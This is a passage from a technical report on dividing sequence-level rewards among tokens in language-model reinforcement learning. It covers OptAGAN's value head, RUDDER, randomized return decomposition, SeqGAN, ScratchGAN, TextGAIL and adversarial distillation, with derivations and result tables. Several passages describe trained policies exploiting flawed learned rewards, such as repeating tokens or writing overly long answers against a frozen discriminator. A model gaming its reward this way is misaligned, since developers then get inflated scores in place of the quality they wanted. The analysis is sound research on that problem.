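$$\sum_i \left(d_i \cdot x\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2$$

stays below a limit that grows only slowly with the number of episodes. Each $d_i \cdot x$ is the error in one episode's total. The bound is therefore tight for combinations of rewards that many episodes measure. For a combination that no episode measures, such as raising $r_a$ by some amount and lowering $r_b$ and $r_c$ by the same amount, only the $\lambda$ term remains. The limit is then so loose that it promises no more than a guess between 0 and 1 would, and Efroni and colleagues assume from the start that true rewards lie in that range.

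Training a policy may not require the missing information. If every text starts with "a" and the policy only chooses between "b" and "c", only the difference of 1 between their rewards matters. An error that raises both $r_b$ and $r_c$ by the same amount acts as a baseline. Similarly, the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues have to compare the totals of whole policies, which doesn't require knowing every step reward. But a designer who wants to read the numbers as each token's contribution does need to know every step reward.

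### All the credit on the last token

Efroni and colleagues consider a finite table of steps that recur across episodes, so that "b" in one text provides evidence about "b" in another. A value head on a language model takes hidden states as input. These depend on the whole prefix, so nearly every hidden state after the first few words is unique to one text.

Such a head can fit every score exactly, with zero loss, without assigning credit to any word. It can output zero at every token except the end token, where it outputs the score of the whole text. The hidden state at the end token can depend on every word, so a sufficiently flexible head can compute any deterministic score there.

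This is only one of infinitely many exact solutions. We can construct others by assigning any number to each unfinished prefix and the true score to each finished text, then rewarding each token with the change from one number to the next, starting from zero. The intermediate numbers cancel in the sum, leaving the true score. *Turns Matter* (2026) notes that the sum is exact even for scores that are not additive, such as a penalty based on the ratio of repeated content. So if a token's reward may depend on the whole prefix, every score is a sum of token rewards, including the one for "very good" and "not bad". Because this is always true, a perfect fit is no evidence that the split is right.

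In practice, a head may never reach the last-token solution. A linear head can reach it only if a weighted sum of the final hidden state's entries equals the score. The loss also pushes every token's output by the same amount, as the worked update in the previous section showed, so a head that starts near zero will tend to spread the score across tokens. This spread comes from the architecture and the training procedure, and a longer run or a larger head could change it.

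The harm from the last-token solution depends on how the policy gradient weights each token. If a token's weight is the sum of rewards from that token onward, every token gets the full score, as it would without a head. Tirotta and Lodi instead print a sum from the start of the sentence up to the token, which would give every token but the last a weight of zero.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call the same difficulty "explaining away". A later state contains enough information to predict the return, so the network ignores the earlier action that caused it. To avoid this, they feed the network only the difference between consecutive states, so that no single input sums up the past. This works for a video game, where they subtract one frame from the next. It is harder to apply to a language model, because its hidden states combine the current token with everything before it.

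### Absolute and squared error

OptAGAN minimises the absolute difference between the sum and the score, whereas Efroni and Ren minimise the squared difference. The choice makes no difference when the fit is exact, but it matters when the head can't distinguish texts with different scores.

Suppose the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the policy succeeds 30% of the time, and the head sees no difference between the successes and the failures. It then has to give all texts the same total $c$. For $c$ between 0 and 1, the average absolute error is

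$$0.3(1-c) + 0.7c = 0.3 + 0.4c,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0$. The average squared error is

$$0.3(1-c)^2 + 0.7c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0.3$. Absolute error leads to the median and squared error to the mean.

Policy-gradient training maximizes the average score, so the head should predict the mean. Suppose the head can distinguish two kinds of answer, one correct 10% of the time and the other 40%. Training with squared error gives them totals of 0.1 and 0.4, while absolute error gives both zero, leaving the policy no signal to prefer the better kind. Absolute error would therefore be a poor choice for training on verified answers. It is less risky for BLEU-1, which takes many values between 0 and 1, because the median and mean of such a score are often close.

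### Why the best policy stays the same

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that replacing a score with step rewards doesn't change which policy is best if the rewards of every episode add up to the original return. They call the two versions of the task return-equivalent. A policy's performance is its average total reward, so if the total is unchanged for every possible text, every policy performs as well as it did before, and the best one is still best. Even the last-token solution meets this condition, as does a random split with the right sum, though a bad split can make learning much slower.

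The theorem applies to undiscounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 on the first token counts as 1, but the same reward a hundred tokens later counts as 0.37. If the head puts the credit early in one text and late in another, training will favor the first text even though both have the same score. An appendix to *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) proves that, with discounting, every policy keeps its value if the redistributed rewards have the same discounted sum as the original ones.

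An imperfect fit breaks the guarantee, because the policy then maximises the sum of the head's outputs, which no longer equals the score. For example, the rewards 0.25, 0.75 and −0.25 for a, b and c fit all three example texts perfectly. But if the policy can also write "b b", the head gives that text a total of 1.5, more than any text in the data, when its real score might be 0.2. The policy will write "b b" more and more often, and if it can choose the length, it will add more b's. Retraining the head on these new texts would correct the error only after the policy had begun to exploit it.

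RUDDER avoids this by adding a reward at the end of the episode equal to the true return minus the rewards already given. For "b b" that is 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3, which brings the total back to 0.2. The correction adds almost no computation in fine-tuning, since training computes the score anyway. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the same correction to conversations by giving the last turn the score minus the credit already assigned. OptAGAN's printed gradient does not include this correction.

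*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's ideas to language models that reason before they answer. It cuts the reasoning into segments and, after each one, measures the probability the model assigns to a reference solution and its answer. A segment's share depends on how much it raises these probabilities. The method then multiplies the weight GRPO gives a text by each segment's share.

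Ielanskyi and colleagues argue that the shares must sum to 1 to preserve the best policy, and that some variants of GRPO violate this, including one that divides by a fixed maximum length instead of the length of the text. That criticism seems mistaken. The policy gradient already gives every token the whole score as its weight, so dividing all weights by the same constant only makes the steps smaller. Dividing by each text's own length does change the goal, because training then maximises the average of the score divided by the length. Return equivalence applies to rewards that training adds up from each token onward, whereas these shares are weights that training uses directly. In their main experiment, they also scale the shares by their L1 norm, which makes the absolute values sum to 1 but not necessarily the shares themselves. For example, shares of 0.6 and −0.4 sum to only 0.2.

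The results are encouraging all the same. Starting from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, they compared RREDCoT with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Minerva | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| MATH-500 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.823 |

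RREDCoT did better on four of the five. An AIME competition has only 30 questions, so a difference of 0.033 is one question. RREDCoT also took 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as GRPO, so GRPO could have been trained for longer with the same compute.

### Fitting the score from a random subset of steps

Ren and colleagues worked with episodes that ran to 1,000 steps, and computing the squared-error loss for one episode requires running the reward network on every step. They therefore pick $K$ of an episode's $T$ steps at random, add up the predicted rewards for those steps and multiply by $T/K$. This estimates the full sum, and they train the network to minimise the squared difference between the estimate and the return.

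The estimate is right on average but varies with the choice of steps, and squaring the difference turns that variation into an extra cost. Their Theorem 1 gives its exact size:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rand-RD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} + \mathbb{E}\left[T^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}\left(\hat r\right) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\right]$$

$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the step rewards within an episode. The text "a b" shows where the extra term comes from. With rewards of 0.25 and 0.75, the full sum equals the score of 1, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}}$ is zero. But with $K = 1$, the sample is either "a", which gives an estimate of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, or "b", which gives 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. Either way, the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. The formula also gives 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, since $T^2$ is 4 and the variance of the two rewards is 0.0625.

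If $K$ equals $T$, the last factor is zero and the ordinary loss remains. At $K = 1$ the factor is 1, and the penalty pulls the rewards within an episode as close together as the data allow. Ren and colleagues show that, for episodes of equal length, the best solution then gives each step the average of $R/T$ over all the episodes that contain it. This is uniform redistribution: every episode divides its return equally, and a step that occurs in several episodes gets the average of its shares. For the three example texts the two extremes are:

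| Token | Full decomposition ($K = 2$) | Uniform redistribution ($K = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| c | −0.25 | 0.125 |

Uniform redistribution ranks the tokens correctly but brings their values closer together. For "a b", the values sum to 0.625 instead of 1.

The penalty also rules out the last-token solution. For a text of 1,000 tokens with a score of 1 and $K = 64$, the last factor in the formula is about 0.015. Putting the whole score on one token gives a loss of about 14.6, while always outputting zero gives a loss of 1. However, the penalty favours equal shares whether or not the tokens contributed equally, so the resulting solution is smoother but still arbitrary.

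For a head on a language model, the case $K = 1$ has a further meaning. The "step" is now the whole prefix including the newest token, and the average of $R/T$ over all texts that share this prefix is the value of the prefix divided by the length. A flexible head trained in this way on the policy's own texts, all of one length, would therefore output scaled values, although its designer set out to find token rewards. (A language model computes the hidden states of the whole text in any case, so subsets would save little compute there. Their use would be the penalty.)

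Ren and colleagues tested the method on MuJoCo, a simulator in which virtual robots learn to run. They replaced the usual reward at each step with the total, given at the end of the episode. They ran each task 30 times from different random starting points, with $K = 64$. The baselines were RUDDER, the uniform method IRCR, and two methods that learn an extra reward in other ways. GASIL rewards behaviour resembling the best past episodes, and LIRPG adjusts its learned reward to improve the true return. In the learning curves, Ren and colleagues' method generally learned from fewer steps and ended with better policies than the baselines.

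Two further comparisons concern the penalty. In the first, subtracting an estimate of the penalty, so that the network minimises the ordinary loss, gave worse results on most tasks. The second varied $K$ from 1 to 128 while keeping 256 steps in each training batch, so a larger $K$ meant fewer episodes per batch. Relatively large subsets generally worked better than very small ones, but on most tasks large values brought only marginal improvement. The clear exception was HalfCheetah, which has the longest episodes because they never end early. Some smoothing therefore helped, but fully uniform redistribution usually did not.

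These tasks suit the method unusually well, because the return was a sum of step rewards before the experimenters hid them, whereas a reward model's score for an essay has no hidden step rewards to recover. Ren and colleagues compared the learned rewards with how far the robot moved at each step and found a high correlation. They also tested their method on four Atari games, with five runs each. It beat the baselines on three, and IRCR won on the fourth.

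### Related steps and known causes

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, observe that consecutive rewards in HalfCheetah are correlated, and object that the usual return decomposition loss treats steps as independent. They model the rewards with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs have similar outputs. A kernel function specifies how strongly the rewards of any two steps are related.

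Xiao and Yu set each step's training target to the return minus the predicted rewards of all other steps. Suppose the head gives each of the six words in the dog caption 0.10, and the score is 0.80. The target for every word is then 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which is 0.20 above its prediction. This gap always equals the error in the predicted total, so it is the same for every step in an episode, although Xiao and Yu write that their method pools the errors of related steps.

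The kernel changes how strongly that number pushes each step. In the previous section's example, one update raised the reward for non-nouns twice as much as the reward for nouns, because the caption had four non-nouns and two nouns. If the kernel treats all nouns as nearly identical, and likewise all other words, each noun gets a push of about 1/2 and each other word about 1/4. The two weights then rise equally, so common kinds of word lose an arbitrary advantage. But once the sum is right, every gap is zero and the pushes stop, so any split with the right sum still fits, including the one that puts everything on the last token.

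Xiao and Yu report faster learning and better final policies than earlier methods on several MuJoCo tasks. The computation grows with the cube of the episode length, so a text twice as long would need eight times as much computation.

Selvakumar's experiment is a better test of whether credit goes to the right place, because the true cause of the return is known. It uses a version of RUDDER's introductory example, in which an agent decides whether to repair a pocket watch and learns 50 steps later whether that was worthwhile. Only the decision at the start affects the return. Selvakumar's alternative to RUDDER counts how often each part of the state changes after each action and uses a statistical test to find the parts that the actions control. It then averages the returns that followed each decision.

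Over 20 runs, the alternative needed 1,532 episodes on average to learn the task, and RUDDER needed 3,327. The test identified the true causal structure every time. RUDDER did learn to make the right decisions, but the number of episodes it needed varied widely between runs, from 1,603 to 10,936.

The counting works because the task has two actions and a state with few components. For a language model completing tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, Selvakumar considered the search for causes intractable. He instead used a rule of thumb that gives extra credit to tool calls that change something in the apps. The success rate rose from 0.354 to 0.458, with one training run for each method.

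## SeqGAN, ScratchGAN and TextGAIL: rewards from a trained text discriminator

Return decomposition needs a score to divide. OptAGAN took its score from BLEU, but several earlier GANs for text trained a second network to supply one. This network, the text discriminator, learns to tell human texts from generated ones, and the language model gets more reward the more likely the discriminator rates its text to be human. (OptAGAN's own discriminator compares sentence vectors and never processes words.)

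Tirotta and Lodi decided against a text discriminator for fine-tuning GPT-2 because using one with GPT-2's full vocabulary takes a lot of computation. They also say that the value head trained faster and gave better results.

### What a full vocabulary costs

A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can make a discriminator expensive in three ways, and Tirotta and Lodi don't specify which they mean.

One drawback of a network that reads tokens is that it needs an embedding, a vector of learned weights, for every token that may occur. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers per vector, the table of embeddings has about 38.6 million weights, compared with 769 in a linear value head. The table takes up memory, and learning it from scratch takes a lot of text because many tokens are rare. It adds little computation, since a 20-token sentence needs only 20 lookups.

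The discriminator doesn't need this extra memory if it uses GPT-2's embeddings and leaves them frozen, because GPT-2 already keeps the table in memory. Both networks then split text into the same tokens. If the discriminator has to adjust the embeddings for its own task, it needs a separate copy, which takes more memory. A discriminator that starts from a different pretrained model also needs memory for that model's table, but it doesn't have to learn the table from scratch.

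A discriminator could skip the embeddings and take GPT-2's frozen hidden states as input. A linear classifier on the last hidden state of a text would have 769 parameters, as many as the value head. The gap between 38.6 million and 769 parameters therefore comes from reusing GPT-2's computation, which a discriminator can also do.

The vocabulary costs more if the discriminator receives a whole vector of token weights at each position. De Rosa and Papa (2022), in *A Survey on Text Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks*, describe this method, called Gumbel-Softmax. The generator doesn't commit to one token but gives every token $i$ a weight

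$$y_i = \frac{e^{(w_i + g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(w_j + g_j)/\tau}},$$

where $w_i$ is the token's logit, $g_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one token. The formula is differentiable, so a gradient can pass from the discriminator back to the generator, and training doesn't need a policy gradient.

To turn these weights into a single embedding, the discriminator has to average the entire table, which takes about 38.6 million multiplications per position. For 32 sentences of 20 tokens, there are 32 million weights. This adds substantial computation and memory use, though GPT-2's output layer already does a multiplication of the same size at every position.

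The vocabulary also matters if the discriminator scores every possible next token. Training can then average over all the choices at a position instead of relying on the one that the policy happened to sample, which makes the gradient less noisy. Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, compare two ways to get such scores from a reward model that steers a language model while it writes. The slow way appends each candidate to the prefix and runs the reward model again. With GPT-2's vocabulary that would take 50,257 runs per position. The fast way runs the model once on the prefix $x$ and combines the resulting vector $h$ with the embedding $e(v)$ of each candidate $v$:

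$$\hat r(v \mid x) = \langle h, w\rangle + \langle h, W e(v)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product of two vectors. The first term scores the prefix, and the second adds the change the candidate would make to that score. With vectors of 768 numbers, $w$ and $W$ together have about 590,000 weights. The fast version can't represent every possible pattern of scores, but it performed about as well as the slow one at reducing toxic language and controlling sentiment.

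A policy gradient needs a score only for the sampled token. SeqGAN, ScratchGAN and TextGAIL work with sampled tokens, so none of them needs vectors of token weights or scores for the whole vocabulary. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues report that training was substantially faster when they scored only the sampled token than with methods that score every token in the vocabulary.

### SeqGAN: completing the text from every token

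Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, trained an LSTM to generate text and used a convolutional network as the discriminator. This network slides windows of different widths over the embeddings of a finished text and outputs the probability $D$ that the text is real. It isn't trained to judge unfinished texts. To estimate the credit of a token $y_t$, Yu and colleagues therefore keep the text up to that token, let the policy complete it $N$ times and average the discriminator's scores:

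$$Q(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\left(Y^{n}\right) \quad \text{for } t < T$$

Here $Y^n$ is the $n$-th completed text. The last token needs no completion and gets the score of the text itself.

The paper doesn't specify $N$. With 16 completions per position, a 20-token text needs 19 × 16 = 304 completions, and the discriminator has to score 305 texts. Although completions get shorter toward the end, they total 3,040 extra tokens, 152 times the length of the original text. The number of extra tokens grows roughly with the square of the length, so a 500-token answer would need about two million. This report later covers rollouts as a way to measure values for reasoning models.

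Each average estimates the value of the prefix that ends with the token. If the discriminator's scores matched the invented values for the dog caption in the first section, "sleeps" would get a weight of 0.40 and "sofa" 0.80. The gradient as printed subtracts no baseline, so even a poor word gets a positive weight. Still, each weight has a clear meaning as the value of a prefix, unlike the outputs of a head fitted to a sum.

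Yu and colleagues ran their main test on artificial data. They gave an LSTM random weights, generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens with it and trained other models to imitate them. Since the LSTM gives the exact probability of any sequence, they scored each model by the average negative log-probability of its imitations under the LSTM, where lower is better.

| Training method | Negative log-probability |
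|---|---|
| None (random tokens) | 10.310 |
| Predicting the next token | 9.038 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU | 8.946 |
| SeqGAN | 8.736 |

The version with BLEU also scored sampled completions and differed from SeqGAN mainly in the reward. The discriminator therefore worked better as a reward than the kind of score OptAGAN uses. But the sequences were meaningless output from a random network, so the result may not carry over to English sentences.

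SeqGAN also did well in a test with human judges. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry each classified 60 poems as human or machine-made. They judged 60% of the real poems to be human, compared with 54% of SeqGAN's and 42% of those from a model trained only to predict the next token. Each source supplied only 20 poems.

When Yu and colleagues updated SeqGAN's generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind the generator and its rewards became misleading. When they pretrained the generator too little, the discriminator classified almost all of its text as machine-written, so nearly all tokens got the same low reward. BLEU has neither problem because it needs no training.

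### ScratchGAN: a reward for every prefix

ScratchGAN avoids the completions by scoring unfinished texts directly. Its discriminator is an LSTM that processes a sentence from left to right and, after each word, estimates the probability $D$ that the words so far come from a real sentence. The reward for the word is

$$r_t = 2D - 1,$$

which runs from −1 for a prefix that is certainly generated to +1 for one that is certainly real. A reward of 0 means that the discriminator can't tell. One pass over a 20-word sentence yields 20 rewards, where SeqGAN with 16 completions per position would need 305 passes.

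Each reward scores a whole prefix, so one bad word can lower all the rewards after it. The rewards are not shares of a single score and don't have to add up to a set total. Suppose $D$ is 0.6 after "A dog" and 0.2 from "sleeps" to the end of the caption. The reward is then +0.2 at "dog" and −0.6 at each of the last four words, although only "sleeps" was a poor choice. Any other word in place of "on" would also have received about −0.6, so this part of the reward acts as a baseline and cancels on average, but it adds noise. Using the change in reward from one prefix to the next, as RUDDER does, would put −0.8 on "sleeps" and 0 on the words after it.

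De Masson d'Autume and colleagues weight each word by the discounted rewards from that word onward. Their best discount factor for news sentences was 0.23, so a reward two words later counts for 5% of its full value. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, it was 0.79, so a reward falls to 5% after about 13 words.

The vocabularies were much smaller than GPT-2's, with 5,700 words for the news sentences and 20,000 for WikiText-103. Each word's embedding had 300 pretrained numbers, which the generator and discriminator shared and kept fixed, and a short part that each network learned separately. The learned part had 64 numbers per word for news and 16 for WikiText-103. The discriminator therefore learned about 365,000 embedding weights for news and 320,000 for WikiText-103, roughly a hundredth of the number in GPT-2's embedding table.

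Other text GANs first train the generator to predict the next word of real sentences. ScratchGAN starts from random weights and learns only from the discriminator's rewards. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues compared it on news sentences with SeqGAN-step, an earlier design, also without pretraining. ScratchGAN's Fréchet distance from real sentences was 0.015, and SeqGAN-step's was 0.084. The team then added ScratchGAN's features one after another to a system similar to SeqGAN-step. Larger batches helped most, because they made the gradient less noisy. Regularization, which keeps the discriminator from memorizing its training sentences, also helped a lot. The other additions were pretrained embeddings and a baseline.

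This ablation doesn't show how much the rewards for each prefix contributed, because SeqGAN-step already had them. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues argue that prefix rewards are necessary early in training, when every finished sentence is obviously fake and a single reward at the end would give the generator nothing to learn from. That fits what happened to SeqGAN after too little pretraining, but a direct test would have removed these rewards from the finished system.

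Training was far more stable than SeqGAN's. In 50 runs from different random starting points, the average distance was 0.018 and none collapsed. Each run took one to five days on one GPU. The resulting model still predicted real news text poorly. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it chooses among at each step, was 154, compared with 42 for an LSTM trained to predict the next word.

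### TextGAIL: one reward per text from a pretrained model

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) replaced the small networks with pretrained ones. The policy is a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator starts from RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters trained to fill in missing words. RoBERTa's vocabulary is about as large as GPT-2's, so a text discriminator of that size was practical for other researchers by the time of OptAGAN.

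The discriminator compares a generated text with a human one written for the same prompt. It computes one logit for each, $z_g$ for the generated text and $z_r$ for the real one, and the reward is

$$p_g = \frac{e^{z_g}}{e^{z_g} + e^{z_r}}.$$

The reward is 0.5 if both texts look equally real and 0.27 if the generated text's logit is lower by 1. Wu and colleagues rescale these rewards and update GPT-2 with PPO. Every token of a text gets the same reward, so TextGAIL improves the score but doesn't divide it among the tokens. To keep training stable, they also mix human texts into the policy's training data, starting at 30% and decreasing later, and give these texts a constant high reward.

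In the human evaluation, workers compared TextGAIL's texts with those of the same GPT-2 fine-tuned only to predict the next token. Five workers judged each sample, with 100 samples per task. For COCO and EMNLP News, the model writes a sentence without a prompt. For CommonGEN, it writes a sentence using three given words, and for ROCStories, it writes the ending of a short story.

| Task | TextGAIL better | Undecided | Ordinary fine-tuning better |
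|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 31.2% | 41.2% | 27.6% |
| EMNLP News | 44.2% | 11.6% | 44.2% |
| CommonGEN | 59.6% | 5.8% | 34.6% |
| ROCStories | 60.5% | 16.1% | 23.4% |

The differences were statistically significant only on the two tasks with prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest that, without a prompt, workers can't judge consistently between two unrelated sentences. Automatic metrics did show a clear gain on COCO but not on the news sentences, which are more than twice as long. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator's rewards were less useful for longer texts. Dividing the reward among tokens might help with those texts, but they didn't try it.

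On CommonGEN, TextGAIL beat ordinary fine-tuning only when its discriminator was pretrained. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning reached a BLEU-2 of 15.7 out of 100, and TextGAIL reached 16.2. The score dropped to 15.1 when the discriminator started from random weights, and to 13.7 when it judged each text alone instead of comparing it with a human-written one.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator responded to meaning. They used it to pick the sensible ending of a story from two options, a distinction BLEU-1 can't make. Although the discriminator wasn't trained for this task, it was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar stories. Without pretraining, the discriminator was close to chance at 51.2%.

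### Was OptAGAN's value head faster and better?

The claim about speed is plausible because the value head trains on hidden states that GPT-2 has already computed, and BLEU-1 only counts words. A discriminator like TextGAIL's is a second network about as large as GPT-2, which has to process every text and be updated throughout training. But Tirotta and Lodi publish no timings and don't describe the discriminator they had in mind. A small classifier on the same frozen hidden states might have trained about as quickly as the value head.

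They give no figures for the better results either. Their tables compare OptAGAN with other complete systems, here on the news sentences:

| System | BLEU-4 | BBLEU-4 | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to predict the next word | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.926 |
| SeqGAN | 0.228 | 0.221 | 1.934 |
| ScratchGAN | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.466 |
| OptAGAN before fine-tuning | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.784 |
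| OptAGAN | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.674 |

OptAGAN has the best scores for both quality (BLEU-4) and diversity (BBLEU-4). However, it starts from BERT and GPT-2, which were pretrained on large amounts of text, while SeqGAN and ScratchGAN use LSTMs that learn mainly from the dataset itself. This pretraining explains almost all of the difference on COCO, where OptAGAN's BLEU-4 was 0.617 even before fine-tuning, compared with 0.478 for ScratchGAN and 0.452 for SeqGAN.

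The results on news sentences are better evidence for the value head, because OptAGAN did worse than ScratchGAN before fine-tuning and better afterwards. But OptAGAN trained on BLEU-1, which is closely related to the measure in the table, while the other two systems trained on a discriminator's judgement.

The Fréchet distance favours ScratchGAN, at 0.466 against 0.674. Tirotta and Lodi attribute this partly to sentence length. ScratchGAN's discriminator receives the position of each word, which helps the generator match the lengths of real sentences, and OptAGAN has nothing comparable. They support the objection with a two-dimensional plot of sentence vectors for another dataset, SNLI, in which ScratchGAN's sentences miss much of the area that real ones cover. The plot shows only 10 to 15% of the variation in the vectors, so it is weak evidence. (The 0.466 here and the 0.015 in the ScratchGAN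 paper come from different sentence encoders and can't be compared.)

A more basic problem with asking whether a head or a discriminator works better is that they do different jobs. A discriminator supplies the score that training is meant to raise, while a head like OptAGAN's divides an existing score among a text's tokens. Training can use both, with the discriminator scoring each text and the head dividing that score.

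The combination would need more upkeep than OptAGAN, where the BLEU score for a given sentence never changes. A discriminator changes as it trains on the policy's newest texts, so a sentence that scores 0.7 early in training may score 0.4 later, and the head would have to learn the new totals. But the discriminator can also learn to recognise the policy's tricks, whereas the policy can exploit a weakness in BLEU throughout training.

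Training the same GPT-2 with whole scores and with divided ones, first from BLEU and then from a discriminator, would separate the effect of dividing the score from the effect of its source. Neither Tirotta and Lodi nor the SeqGAN, ScratchGAN and TextGAIL papers report such a comparison.

### Adversarial rewards for large language models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to discriminators for tasks that have good example texts but no metric or checker to score new ones. One such task is distillation, which trains a small model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. If the teacher is available only through a company's interface, the student's developers can collect its answers but can't see its token probabilities.

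Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. It starts as a copy of the student with an added head that outputs one number at the last token. Its loss for a pair of answers is

$$-\log \sigma\left(D(y_{\text{teacher}}) - D(y_{\text{student}})\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the same comparison as in TextGAIL, since a softmax over two logits depends only on their difference. The student trains with GRPO to raise its own score, and all the tokens of an answer share the same weight.

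Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. GPT-4o graded the results on a test set of user prompts, and the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before | Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
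| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Human judges also preferred the students trained with the discriminator in most comparisons. GPT-4o's scores may be slightly too high, though, because it was told to consider the level of detail and the students' answers may have gained from being longer. The largest student's answers grew from 322 to 439 tokens on average, while the teacher's averaged 329.

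One of their experiments shows why the discriminator has to keep changing. When they trained it first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, training remained stable for thousands of steps. The method requires a second network as large as the student, but making the discriminator larger than that didn't improve the results. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

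A discriminator that follows the student too closely can itself become unstable. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses this by filling part of each discriminator batch with answers from earlier versions of the student. With this change, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once during training instead of six times. In earlier experiments with ScratchGAN, training against past versions of the generator brought no benefit.

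Other work applies the same idea to reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy together with a critic that reasons about which of two answers came from an expert, so training doesn't need a program that checks answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps the correctness check and adds a discriminator that rewards similarity to human demonstrations.

These systems give one reward per text. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also trained a discriminator that scores individual tokens. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. A discriminator trained only to separate expert solutions from the policy's might learn to recognise style, so Fanconi et al. count the policy's solutions as good if they reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are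 solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted.

They compared scores at the last token only, at every fifteenth token and at every token. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Model | Fine-tuning on expert solutions | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
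| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

Across three datasets and three models, scoring only the last token worked best in seven of nine cases. Fanconi and colleagues explain that scoring every token lets more of the discriminator's mistakes into the reward. But they average the scores over each solution and give all its tokens the same weight, so the experiment doesn't test whether giving tokens different credit helps.

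They checked the token scores directly, which few studies do. They took correct solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the token where the score dropped most. With Llama3.1-8B, the largest drop was within one token of the error in 65.8% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 47.6%, although training with the same kind of scores had reduced that model's accuracy on GSM8K to 38.4%.

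The drop is informative because, during training, every token in a good solution is labeled "good" and every token in a bad one "bad". The score at each token therefore estimates how likely the solution is to be good given the text so far, much like a value, and a sudden drop resembles a negative advantage. The test may be somewhat easy, since the discriminator had already trained on expert solutions with inserted errors, and a policy's own mistakes can be subtler than a swapped operator.

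## Token rewards from preference data: learned guidance and RED

Many qualities that developers want from a language model, such as helpfulness, have no metric like BLEU. Developers usually collect comparisons instead, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each comparison covers whole texts and doesn't include a score. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a new network to turn these comparisons into token rewards. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the token rewards from an ordinary reward model, without training a new network.

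### Fitting token rewards to a preference

The network of Yang and colleagues gives each token a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the token and its prefix. In the simplest version, the rewards of text $i$ add up to a total $S_i$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons that TextGAIL also uses, turns two totals into the probability that text $i$ is the better one. If text $i$ won the comparison, the loss is

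$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(S_i)}{\exp(S_i) + \exp(S_j)}, \qquad S_k = \sum_{t} r\left(s_t^k, a_t^k\right).$$

If the preferred text has a total of 3 and the rejected one a total of 2, the predicted probability is 0.73. As with OptAGAN's loss, every token in a text gets the same push, here 0.27 upward in the preferred text and downward in the rejected one.

A preference constrains the rewards even less than a score does. OptAGAN's outputs have to add up to a known number, but a preference depends only on the difference between two totals, so adding 1 to both changes nothing. The limit of 1 per token rules out the solution that puts all the credit on the last token. If two texts differed in only one token reward, their totals could differ by at most 1, and the predicted probability of a preference couldn't exceed 0.73. Predicting a preference with 95% confidence requires a difference of about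 2.9, so at least three token rewards have to contribute, but the preference doesn't determine which ones.

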